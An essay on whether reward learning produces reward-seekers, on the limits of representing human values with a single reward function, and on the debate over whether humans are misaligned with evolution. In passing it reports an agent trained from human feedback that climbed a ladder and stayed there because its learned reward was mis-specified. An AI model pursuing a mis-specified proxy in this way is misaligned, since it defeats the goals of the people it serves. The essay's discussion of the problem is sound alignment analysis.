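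No past reward had strengthened approaching that lever, so Turner's account can't be right in its simplest form, where stored strengths alone determine what an animal does. The rats could not have been relying on remembered pleasure either, because the water had always tasted horrible. They must have wanted the lever because of both what they had learned about it and what their bodies now needed. Keramati and Gutkin's proposed homeostatic reward changes with the body's state, and a learner with a model of the world could use it to revalue the lever at once. Shard theory can allow for this too, but only if shards do some planning and bodily needs can change what they favour.

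### Refusing drugs

Most people believe that heroin would be intensely rewarding, yet they avoid it, which would be puzzling if they wanted the reward signal above everything else. Researchers have proved that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, and a learner using one of them would cross the world for a powerful drug. But Turner points out that the proofs assume the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which real people don't do and couldn't survive.

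Steve Byrnes thinks this supports a more limited conclusion. Many people who avoid heroin have never tried it, so their reward systems have never reinforced taking it. Someone who tried it many times might well come to want it. If so, avoiding the drug shows that the learner's experience was incomplete, not that reward learning leads away from reward. Byrnes also grants that a learner can deliberately keep its experience incomplete. For example, a person who foresees addiction has a reason not to try heroin.

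People who have taken a drug and then given it up are therefore better evidence. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Only about one in eight became addicted again within three years of coming home, although many more used the drug at least once. Their experience fits shard theory's claim that learned desires depend on context, since home had few of the sights and routines that had accompanied their drug use. It counts against the idea that anyone who has felt a strong enough reward will pursue it whatever the consequences. A hedonist can still say that the men expected a more pleasant life without heroin, which was surely true of many of them.

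### Would you plug in?

A better test of hedonism would offer more pleasure over a whole life and take away everything else. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. Most people say they would refuse, as did 84% of students when Dan Weijers gave them Nozick's scenario. If people wanted only pleasant experiences, they should accept.

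Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the usual refusal is best explained by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. To test for this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all their lives, and gave them the chance to leave. He told different groups different things about the life waiting outside:

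| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No details, except that it is unlike their present life | 46% |
| A rich artist in Monaco | 50% |

Many more people should have left if they cared greatly about being in contact with reality, but hardly anyone should have given up a pleasant life for an unknown one if they cared only about pleasure. The groups had only about 24 students each, but the results suggest that attachment to the familiar explains a good part of people's usual refusal to enter the machine. Weijers later tried to remove this bias altogether by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half of their life in the machine, and opinion was split fairly evenly.

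*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other suspected distortions. People may doubt that the machine would work, overreact to the creepy description, or find it hard to give up responsibility for their loved ones. The last is an odd thing to count as a distortion. A person who refuses because their children would be left without a parent cares about what happens to the children outside the machine, and inferential hedonists say that nobody ultimately does.

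After these corrections, the surveys no longer show that nearly everyone prefers reality to pleasure. But about half of the respondents still make a choice that hedonism doesn't predict, unless some further bias affects all of them. A hedonist could say that the thought of the machine makes these people uncomfortable now, and that they refuse in order to end the discomfort. But a hedonist who says this has given up the view that people choose the future they expect to enjoy most. The surveys are also little evidence for or against the other two answers, since both allow that people may want contact with reality.

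### Can Turner argue from humans to trained agents?

Turner uses humans as evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Humans learn from reward but care about many other things, so learning from reward probably tends to produce agents that care about things other than reward. This inference from humans has problems, regardless of whether AI systems turn out this way.

Critics reply that humans are not pure reinforcement learners. The brain also learns by predicting what it will sense next, and it has innate reflexes and other mechanisms, any of which might be why people care about their children or fear death. Byrnes answers that programmers call an artificial system a reinforcement learner even though many parts of its program have nothing to do with reward. His answer meets the objection that humans are not "pure" reinforcement learners, but it doesn't identify which part of the brain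 makes people care about the world.

A more serious difficulty is that learning from reward may usually produce reward-seekers, but natural selection may have worked against this in our ancestors because reward-seekers left fewer descendants. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson make a similar argument about parents, which Garson finds convincing. A parent who wants only to feel good will look after a child as long as that is the best way to feel good, while a parent who wants the child to be well has a more direct motive. Sober and Wilson argue that the direct motive leads to better parenting and requires no more energy, so selection probably favoured it.

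Turner replies that a reward-seeker might have done well. Someone who cared only about the good feeling of having friends would still need to treat their friends well. Selection also failed to remove some shortcuts to reward, such as masturbation. But when asked, Turner concedes that a reward-seeker probably wouldn't die for their child.

This dispute affects how strongly the human case supports Turner's general claim that reward learning usually doesn't produce reward-seekers. Suppose someone starts with even odds on the claim. If it is true, we would certainly expect humans to care about the world. If it is false, humans might still care about the world because of selection, with probability q. Seeing that they do care multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1/q. One critic used 80% as an example of q, which gives a factor of 1.25 and raises the claim's probability from 50% to about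 56%. Turner put q at around 20%, which gives a factor of 5 and raises the probability to 83%. Nobody has a good way to measure q, so the human case supports the claim to some degree, but perhaps only slightly.

Byrnes would weaken the claim to say that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in learning, getting the reward and doing the rewarded task nearly always go together, so the learner may come to want the task, the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which.

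### Tests that could separate the three answers

Nearly all the evidence on brain stimulation comes from animals and people who had already felt it. The most informative evidence would come from choices made just before the first stimulation. Suppose patients who are about to receive electrodes for medical reasons learn that one setting will strongly activate their reward-learning system without giving them any pleasure. A person who wanted the signal itself would ask for that setting, but a hedonist would have no reason to. On Turner's account, nobody would have a reason to ask for it until a few accidental uses had strengthened the habit of using it.

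To separate hedonism from the other answers, researchers would need to remove pleasure without affecting learning. Suppose a drug did this for a day, and a baker who took it knew there would be no good feelings to look forward to, then or later. If inferential hedonism is true, the baker should see no reason to take a cake to a sick neighbour, except to avoid some pain. If the baker still goes, expecting neither pleasure nor relief, then wanting would be completely separate from expected pleasure, which Garson says would refute inferential hedonism.

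The reward theory of desire is harder to test against Turner's view, because it is mainly about what wanting is. The two views differ about cases where the brain stops treating something as a reward but the habit of pursuing it remains. Suppose researchers blocked the learning signal that the baker's brain produces when a neighbour enjoys a cake. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the baker would immediately stop wanting the neighbour's enjoyment for its own sake, whatever the baker did next. On Turner's view, the baker would go on wanting it, because thirty years of past rewards would still shape what the baker noticed, planned and chose.

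## Whether one reward function can represent a person's values

After thirty years of rewards, the baker may care about good bread, the neighbours, a full night's sleep and telling the truth. These sometimes conflict, as when a neighbour asks for an honest opinion of a dry cake. One reward function can represent the baker's values only if they can all be measured on a single scale.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that one reward function can always represent a person's values. His reward hypothesis holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward expressed as a single number. *Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with Silver, Singh and a colleague, made the bolder proposal that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it.

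### What preferences have to be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent has observed and done, and between gambles over histories. They then list five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
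|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | Has no view on whether justice or mercy matters more |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in a circle | Prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third thing to both options doesn't change the preference | Prefers an apple to a banana, but a coin toss for banana or chocolate to one for apple or chocolate |
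| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Won't accept even a tiny risk of telling a lie, for any sum |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor for that step | Wants to turn left only after having turned left before |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone who meets them acts as if giving each outcome a number, called its utility, and choosing the gamble with the highest average. The reward hypothesis then follows easily, because the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

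r(step, history) = u(history, then step) − u(history)

This reward may depend on everything that has ever happened to the agent. The fifth condition allows a simpler reward that depends only on the latest step, which researchers call a Markov reward. It satisfies

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ × u(history)

where the discount factor γ can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

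People often violate the axioms of expected utility theory. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice just removes an 89% chance of $1 million from both options, so under the Independence axiom their preference shouldn't change.

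Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them, so an inconsistent choice may be a mistake. But someone has to decide which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

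### Always left or always right

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies simple tasks that no Markov reward can express, such as always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Suppose a person walks down two corridors, one after the other, and can keep to the left or the right in each. Someone wants the walker to be consistent, so "always left" and "always right" are both fine but switching sides is not. The reward may depend only on the corridor and the side. Let keeping left earn a in the first corridor and c in the second, and let keeping right earn b and d. The four returns are:

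| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always left | a + γc |
| Always right | b + γd |
| Left, then right | a + γd |
| Right, then left | b + γc |

Together, the two consistent policies use the same four rewards as the two inconsistent ones, so each pair has the same total return. If both consistent policies earn the highest possible return, G, the inconsistent ones must also add up to 2G. Neither can earn more than G, so both earn exactly G. Any reward function that makes "always left" and "always right" best therefore makes switching sides just as good.

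For example, with no discounting, keeping left might earn 1 in each corridor, for a return of 2. Keeping right must then also earn 2. If going right earns 1 in each corridor, all four policies tie. If it earns 2 in the first and 0 in the second, going right and then left earns 3, more than either consistent policy.

The proof by Abel and colleagues uses the same case with the action labels swapped in one state, so that the agent should choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and nearly every environment had some sets that no Markov reward could express.

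The problem disappears if the walker remembers the first corridor, because a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side in the second then makes the two consistent policies best. Human values often depend on the past in this way. For example, handing someone £20 may be a gift or the repayment of a loan. The counterexample shows that the reward can't depend only on the present moment, but because people have memories, it doesn't show that no reward function could represent their values. However, a reward that can depend on the whole past is hard to learn from, because the number of possible pasts grows so fast that thirty choices between left and right allow more than a billion.

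Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that separate rewards can pick out any set of policies that always do the same thing in the same state. In the corridors, one reward could give 1 for keeping left in the first and −1 for keeping left in the second, and another could reverse the signs. Only policies that keep to the same side in both corridors would then have both totals at zero or above.

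Abel and colleagues also describe a kind of preference that a reward function can't represent even with memory. Someone may want to be a person who would refuse a bribe, although nobody will ever offer one. Policies of refusing and taking bribes then lead to the same life and the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. This assumption leaves out the concern many people have for their own character. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that thinking of oneself as honest is part of a person's history, and could earn a reward.

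### Two concerns on one scale

Suppose someone scores three jobs for income and for time with their family. Two of the jobs score (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a more balanced one scores (4, 4). If income has a fixed weight w and family time has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced job never has the highest total, though many people would choose it.

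Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, raise this kind of objection against Silver and colleagues, who had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. But the difficulty comes from adding the scores with fixed weights, and a scalar reward can combine them in other ways. If the person adds the square roots of the scores, the result is still one number, but each of the extreme jobs is worth about 3.2 and the balanced one is worth 4. This person would also choose the balanced job over a coin toss between the extreme ones, although the toss averages 5 on both counts. All these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

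The rule becomes more complicated when choices add up over time. Suppose the scores describe weeks instead of jobs. Alternating a week of work with a week at home gives (10, 10) over a fortnight, while two balanced weeks give (8, 8). Someone who cares about the fortnight as a whole should alternate. But if we apply the square-root rule to each week separately, the total reward is 8 for two balanced weeks and about 6.3 for alternating. To favor alternating, the reward for a week at home has to depend on what happened the week before, so memory is again necessary.

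Vamplew and colleagues also argue that people don't trade off their concerns at a fixed rate. Pain needs an immediate response but hunger can wait for hours, and food is worth more to a hungry person. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* criticizes the reward hypothesis but accepts that these varying trade-offs don't refute it. A reward function can take hunger as one of its inputs, as homeostatic reward does.

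Vamplew and colleagues make a more practical argument, that keeping rewards separate helps a person adapt when their priorities change. Suppose the person who took the balanced job has a child who falls ill, and time at home now matters much more. If they had learned only an overall value for each job, they would have to learn those values again, but if they had kept the two scores separate, they could rank the jobs again at once. This is a good reason for a brain to keep its rewards separate, and recent work has found individual dopamine neurons that signal errors about different features. But the argument concerns how a brain should store its values, and one number could still summarise them at any given moment.

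### Limits and absolute priorities

Some goals include a limit. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible while keeping the average risk of injury to 1% a day. A short trip yields 4 kilos at a risk of 1%, a long trip yields 10 kilos at a risk of 2%, and staying at home yields no food and carries no risk. The forager prefers the short trip to the long one because the long trip exceeds the limit.

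Now suppose the forager tosses a coin each morning, staying at home on heads and taking a trip on tails. With the short trip, this plan brings an average of 2 kilos a day at a risk of 0.5%. With the long trip, it brings 5 kilos at a risk of exactly 1%. The long trip is now within the limit and brings more food, so the preference has reversed and Independence fails. The coin toss with the long trip is also the best plan available, but no scalar reward can make it the only best plan. Its value would be halfway between the values of always staying at home and always taking the long trip, so one of those would be at least as good.

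*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that bodily drives work like this because the body has lethal limits. That doesn't quite follow, because the forager's limit applies to an average over gambles, whereas a lethal limit on blood sugar applies to the level itself. A reward function with a large enough penalty near the dangerous level could represent most of what an animal needs to do. People also seem willing to accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits, as when they drive to a restaurant.

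Absolute priorities cause a different problem. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by one value and uses the others only to break ties. Suppose someone puts honesty first in this way, and a reward function gives −1,000,000 for a lie and 1 for each pound earned. A person maximizing this reward would not lie for any ordinary sum. But a one-in-a-billion chance of telling a lie lowers the expected reward by only 0.001, so they would take that chance for a pound. A bigger penalty only makes the acceptable chance smaller. Some people say they hold absolute values like this, although very few could live without taking any such chance.

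### Values that resist ranking

Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two uses of the word. In the weaker sense, a person can rank the options but can't say how much better one is than another. For example, someone may prefer oatmeal to cereal for breakfast but find it meaningless to ask by how much. In the stronger sense, which the philosopher Joseph Raz uses, the options can't be ranked at all.

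The weaker kind need not be a problem for representing values with a reward function, since preferences between gambles can show how far apart the options are. If someone would rather have cereal for certain than toss a coin for oatmeal or no breakfast, cereal is more than halfway up the scale from no breakfast to oatmeal. The stronger kind is a problem because it violates Completeness.

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Many people would deny that either is better for them. If the two were exactly equal, with a value of 50 each, a slightly higher salary would raise accounting to 51 and make it the better career. But most people who were torn between the careers would still be torn after a small pay rise, so the two can't have been equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It is a serious problem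 for a scalar reward, because if neither of two numbers is larger, they must be equal.

Raz concludes that such careers are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A simpler explanation is that one career is better but the person doesn't know which. The numbers would then exist but be hard to discover, and a small pay rise would reduce the uncertainty only slightly. The example alone can't rule this out. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang also distinguishes incomparability from indeterminacy, where there is no definite fact about which ranking is right.

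*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. One way around this limit is to represent a person by several functions and count one option as better only if all the functions agree. If one function favours accounting by 5 and another favours skydiving by 5, adding 1 to accounting in both still leaves them in disagreement, as the example requires.

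*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* offers an evolutionary argument against Completeness. Grass and grasshoppers succeed in different ways, and nothing makes one the better organism, so evolution provides no complete ranking of organisms. That may well be true, but it is about comparing species, and a single grasshopper could still have complete preferences.

People torn between careers eventually pick one, and a reward function can always fit the choice by giving that career a higher number. The higher number doesn't show that the person valued that career more, because it was assigned only to match what they did.

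### Whether the function stays the same

Even if one reward function represented someone's values today, it might not represent them next week or in a different setting. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) gives the example of someone who happily orders chocolate ice cream, then discovers that the stall also sells pistachio, which they like even more. The chocolate is now a little disappointing, even though it tastes the same.

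The largest data set came from Bavard and colleagues, who tested 800 people. Participants first learned by trial and error to choose the better of two abstract symbols. In some pairs, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one did so 25% of the time. Other pairs had the same odds but gave only 1 point. The researchers then paired the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, with the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. Participants chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time.

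Molinaro and Collins explain this by a reward for reaching a goal, in this case picking the best option available at the time:

reward = ω × goal reached + (1 − ω) × points

"Goal reached" is 1 or 0, and ω is its weight, which averaged 0.56 in this data set. Suppose 10 points count as 1 and 1 point counts as 0.1. A win with the 10-point symbol is then worth 1, and the symbol wins 25% of the time, so its value is 0.25. A win with the 1-point symbol is worth 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.6, and the symbol wins 75% of the time, so its value is about 0.45. People who learned this way would choose the 1-point symbol, even though it earns fewer points on average.

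The main rival theory is that the brain rescales each outcome to the range of available outcomes, much as Rayo and Becker proposed for happiness. Across three published data sets with a total of 935 people, the goal model did as well as or better than the rescaling model. It also did better in a new experiment with 50 people, which Molinaro and Collins then replicated. The evidence is less decisive for individuals. In the data from Bavard and colleagues, the goal model best described about 34% of participants, the rescaling model 19%, and other models the rest.

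The goals in that research involved winning points, but *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) tested whether people can learn from outcomes that have no value. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks of trials, a correct answer earned a point. In others, each trial first showed two abstract images, one labelled as the goal and the other as not the goal, and a correct answer produced the goal image.

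People learned from the images, but less well than from points. In the first experiment, which had 54 participants after exclusions, accuracy was between 3 and 10 percentage points higher with points than with even a single goal image. Some blocks used two, three or four pairs of images, and accuracy fell steadily as the number rose, even though each trial showed the only goal that mattered. Participants were also no worse at recognising the goal image when there were more pairs. Molinaro and Collins infer that people were trying to hold all the goals in working memory, which left less room for learning the keys.

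The second experiment, with 51 participants, used geometric figures and kept the number of goals the same. In some blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals, such as whether a figure was filled. In others, participants had to combine shape, colour and filling. Accuracy was between 3 and 13 percentage points higher when one feature was enough, although participants weren't told to look for a rule. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people compress a list of goals into a simple reward function, which takes little effort to use. In another of their six experiments, participants started with no preference between goal images and other images but came to prefer the goal images, much as people come to value an acquired reward.

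The participants were all undergraduates at one university, and an experimenter chose their goals. They may have wanted the images only as a sign that they were doing well. Even so, within seconds a label could change what they learned from, which would be hard to explain if human rewards came from a fixed list of things such as food, money and praise. People may still have a fixed function that rewards reaching whatever goal they have at the moment, but we can learn little from that function until we know the goal.

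### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't work out a person's reward function from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and lapses. Suppose a dieter eats a slice of cake. Very different combinations predict this:

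| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Likes cake | Does what the function rewards most |
| Hates cake | Does what the function rewards least |
| Cares about nothing | Eats cake regardless |
| Prefers losing weight to eating cake | Gives in to temptation |

Even a whole lifetime of behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) would produce that behaviour from it. An observer who picks one combination of planner and reward function and acts on it can't rule out doing at least half as much harm as the worst possible choice would.

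Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify their values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Every successful explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. One that lists the behaviour and adds "and the person cares about nothing" contains hardly anything else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation would also have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number influences what this person will pay for wine, and why such numbers seem to influence people more when they are buying chocolate.

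Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the function and the planner takes only a few extra characters of code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. This part of the argument is very hard to dispute, but the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture and depends partly on the programming language.

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Asking a dieter what they want helps only if we assume the answer is honest and well informed, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

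The proof treats the planner as a black box, so evidence from inside the brain could narrow the options. For example, if a signal makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did, it makes little sense to describe the signal as a punishment that the animal seeks. But nobody has such evidence for most human values, and a person's reward signal may differ from what they would say they value.

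### Mistaking means for ends

Even an observer who assumes that people choose sensibly can misread them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

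Marklund and colleagues trace the error to the difference between reward and value. People choose an option partly for what it will lead to, but common methods for learning rewards from choices assume they choose it for what it contains. In the simplest case, where each choice is between single steps, such a method learns the person's value function and treats it as their reward function.

A three-state example shows how much damage a small error of this kind can do. In one version, someone loves travelling, and a day trip has a reward of 20. Before each trip they must spend a day packing, which has a reward of −1. Ordinary days have a reward of 0, and a chance to travel comes about once every hundred days. A full cycle then lasts about 102 days and earns 19, an average of roughly 0.19 a day.

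An observer sees that this person packs whenever a trip is possible and wrongly concludes that packing has a reward of 1. By the observer's figures, taking trips earns 21 every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while packing every day and never leaving earns 1 a day. A helper who relied on these figures would have the person pack every day and never leave. The person would actually get −1 a day, the worst possible result, even though the observer had given packing only a twentieth of the reward for a trip.

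The error is serious here because the traveller can't have the good thing often but can repeat the step before it without limit. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent whose reward function came from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The correct answer is harder to determine for people. Selection seems to have turned means such as food and play into ends. If Rigoli is right, learning does the same within a lifetime, and someone who has packed happily for thirty years may have come to enjoy packing for its own sake. An observer could test this by separating the activity from its usual result. If the person keeps packing after the trips stop, packing has probably become an end. Likewise, if Alice still chooses vegetables when the ice cream is just as healthy,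 she probably likes them.

### Fitting behaviour and causing it

The theorems about the reward hypothesis show when some reward function fits a person's preferences, but not that a reward function produces them. For example, a person might always order tea if there is any, coffee if there is no tea, and water if there is neither. A function that gives tea 3, coffee 2 and water 1 fits these choices, but the person may be following a habit, with nothing in their brain that corresponds to the numbers. Robson's theorem about utility functions has the same limitation.

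To support a claim about causes, researchers have to find a quantity in the brain and show that changing it changes what the person learns or does. Experiments that stimulate dopamine neurons have shown this in animals, at least for simple learning. The experiments with labelled images come closer to showing it in people, since the experimenter changed which outcome counted as a success and the participants learned from the new one. But a label also gives information, so someone who knows that the purple image means "correct" can work out which key to press without finding the image rewarding.

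Reward can also shape behaviour that no simple function fits. If Molinaro and Collins's model is right, a reward signal trained the people who chose the symbol worth 0.75 points over the one worth 2.5. But anyone who inferred those people's values from that choice, assuming they cared only about points, would conclude that they preferred fewer points to more.

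## Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

Whether people still serve the fitness that selection favoured in their ancestors depends on whether one looks at their aims, their number of children, or the size of the population. Hardly anyone consciously aims to spread their genes, which is roughly Soares's point in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The average person has some children, though probably fewer than they could raise. There are more than eight billion humans, far more than any other species of ape.

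### The case that humans are a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, treats selection as an optimiser whose score is something like the number of copies of human genes. On that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times what we would expect of a typical great ape species. Cannell thinks it is a mistake to criticise one detail of a design that scores so highly, such as people using condoms or giving no thought to their genes. A brain that consciously calculated fitness would probably have done worse.

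For Cannell, real misalignment would mean a score near zero, with a species becoming intelligent, losing interest in reproducing and dying out. If that were common, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, but we don't. Cannell grants that we could never have found ourselves in a species that had already died out this way.

The absence of ruins from other species is weak evidence, because humans are the only species on Earth known to have built cities, and one case can't show how often such species fail.

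The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that Cannell had the wrong score. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Benson-Tilsen's example is a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species a little with every extra copy. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a fraction p of a species carries the gene, and each individual reproduces alone:

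offspring of a carrier = 1.2 − 0.3p

offspring of a non-carrier = 1.1 − 0.3p

Carriers of the gene always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. Each individual then leaves only 0.9 offspring, and the population shrinks by a tenth every generation. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it helped everyone.

Cannell replied that a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, all of them carriers, would score perfectly on this measure, though nobody would call that a success. Cannell also argued that selection between groups works against such genes. Benson-Tilsen answered that the vast majority of the selection that shaped humans happened within the species.

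Benson-Tilsen's measure is closer to the one biologists use to explain why a gene spread, and population size is largely irrelevant to it. If every couple had twice as many surviving children, the next generation would be twice as large, but no one's genes would make up a larger share of it as a result.

The population also grew for reasons that had little to do with wanting descendants. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* puts the population at 2.49 billion in 1950 and about 8.3 billion in 2026. Life expectancy rose from 46 years to 74 over the same period, while births per woman fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2. So the population more than tripled largely because people lived longer and more children survived, even though women came to have fewer than half as many babies. If only the score matters and not the reasons for it, as Cannell can argue, then "alignment" describes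 how things turned out and has little to do with what people want.

### What people would do with more power

Cannell and Benson-Tilsen continued the argument in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell pointed out that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, because selection works by trying many variants and losing most of them. An animal that chose not to breed has the same effect on selection as one that died young.

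Benson-Tilsen thought it made a great difference to what the animal was trying to do. Sperm donation is an easy way for a man to have many children, yet few men are interested. Cannell replied that some men go to great lengths to donate, even unpaid, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father more children. Benson-Tilsen accepted most of these men as genuine examples, along with women who freely decide to have a dozen children, but thought such people were very rare. When Cannell also gave Elon Musk as an example, Benson-Tilsen asked how many sperm donations Musk could make if he actually tried.

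Cannell's other defence is that a brain running on 20 watts has to pursue stand-ins for fitness because it can't calculate fitness. Simulations by Singh and colleagues support this general idea, but it doesn't explain the lack of interest in sperm banks, since anyone can work out that donating sperm can produce children.

Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument about explicit aims, but the two disagreed more deeply about what today's large population shows. Benson-Tilsen argued that people develop technology for their own purposes and gain power from it, and that the additional copies of human DNA are, for now, side effects. We should judge what people want by what they do once they no longer need those side effects. Benson-Tilsen, for one, hopes to end the continual increase in DNA.

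Cannell called this circular, because describing the success as temporary assumes that it will end. Benson-Tilsen replied that people's stated intentions are also evidence, and that they exist now. That seems right, but one person's hopes are a poor guide to what billions of people would do with powers nobody has yet. Birth figures are a better guide, because they show what people have done as they gained money and control over their own fertility.

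Benson-Tilsen stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution's goals. A program that searches for faster chip layouts selects very strongly for speed but has no preferences about the future of the world, and neither does evolution. Benson-Tilsen proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. The term applies to humans without implying that evolution has goals.

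### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, doubts that selection favoured any one thing consistently enough for humans to be misaligned with it. In Sotala's view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular setting, and is not a target that selection steers towards. For example, some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote. Making both takes energy, so selection can favour making them in one setting and not making them in another. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) lends this view some support. It argues that under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness, fitness measures the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

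A critic of Sotala replied that a Go-playing program also has to change its tactics when its opponents improve, and is still rewarded for winning. Bacteria that gain a toxin and later lose it likewise leave more descendants each time. Sotala answered that reward shaped the Go program towards winning itself, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of motives, some directly about children and some not. But this answer is very close to what Yudkowsky says about the "thousand shards of desire".

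The critic also argued that the analogy needs only some broad drives, such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death, rather than a fixed target. These drives leave the brain to work out what to do, and when the world changes, they can lead to actions that never faced selection. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox without evolving any new drive.

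Sotala agrees that behaviour can change like this, by some unknown amount, but rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows a catastrophic break. People from the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease, and might have approved. Most people still want children. The correction removes the idea that humans once served a single aim and then abandoned it, but it still allows a comparison between what selection favoured and what people now do.

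*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, makes a different correction by distinguishing units of heredity from molecules of DNA. If fitness meant the number of copies of the molecule, an animal could easily raise it by packing spare copies of its genome into every cell. Animals don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of the nucleus that holds their DNA. Fitness instead depends on the trait spreading. The essay then argues that most people want there to be many future people who resemble them in body and mind, so humans are at least "somewhat" aligned with the spread of their genes.

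The point about molecules is sound, but the conclusion is weaker, because people can want there to be others like them without wanting their own traits to become more common relative to their neighbours'. A childless baker who is glad that the village school is full is one example.

The essay also suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have led to fewer people in the end. Our ancestors might have spent less effort on their communities and on understanding their surroundings, and might never have reached the industrial revolution, which let the population grow rapidly. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this. The commenter said we can measure how many babies people have, and that the number is well above chance but well below the maximum possible. Whether to call this "aligned" was, the commenter thought, a matter of interpretation.

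Some biologists have little patience with these discussions. PZ Myers wrote in Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (September 2026) that AI advocates in an online conversation were using the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". His complaint is about language and doesn't settle who is right about birth rates, but inconsistent use of terms could provoke it. In the dispute between Cannell and Benson-Tilsen alone, "fitness" has three meanings: the number of copies of a gene, its share of the gene pool, and the size of the species.

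### Births around the world

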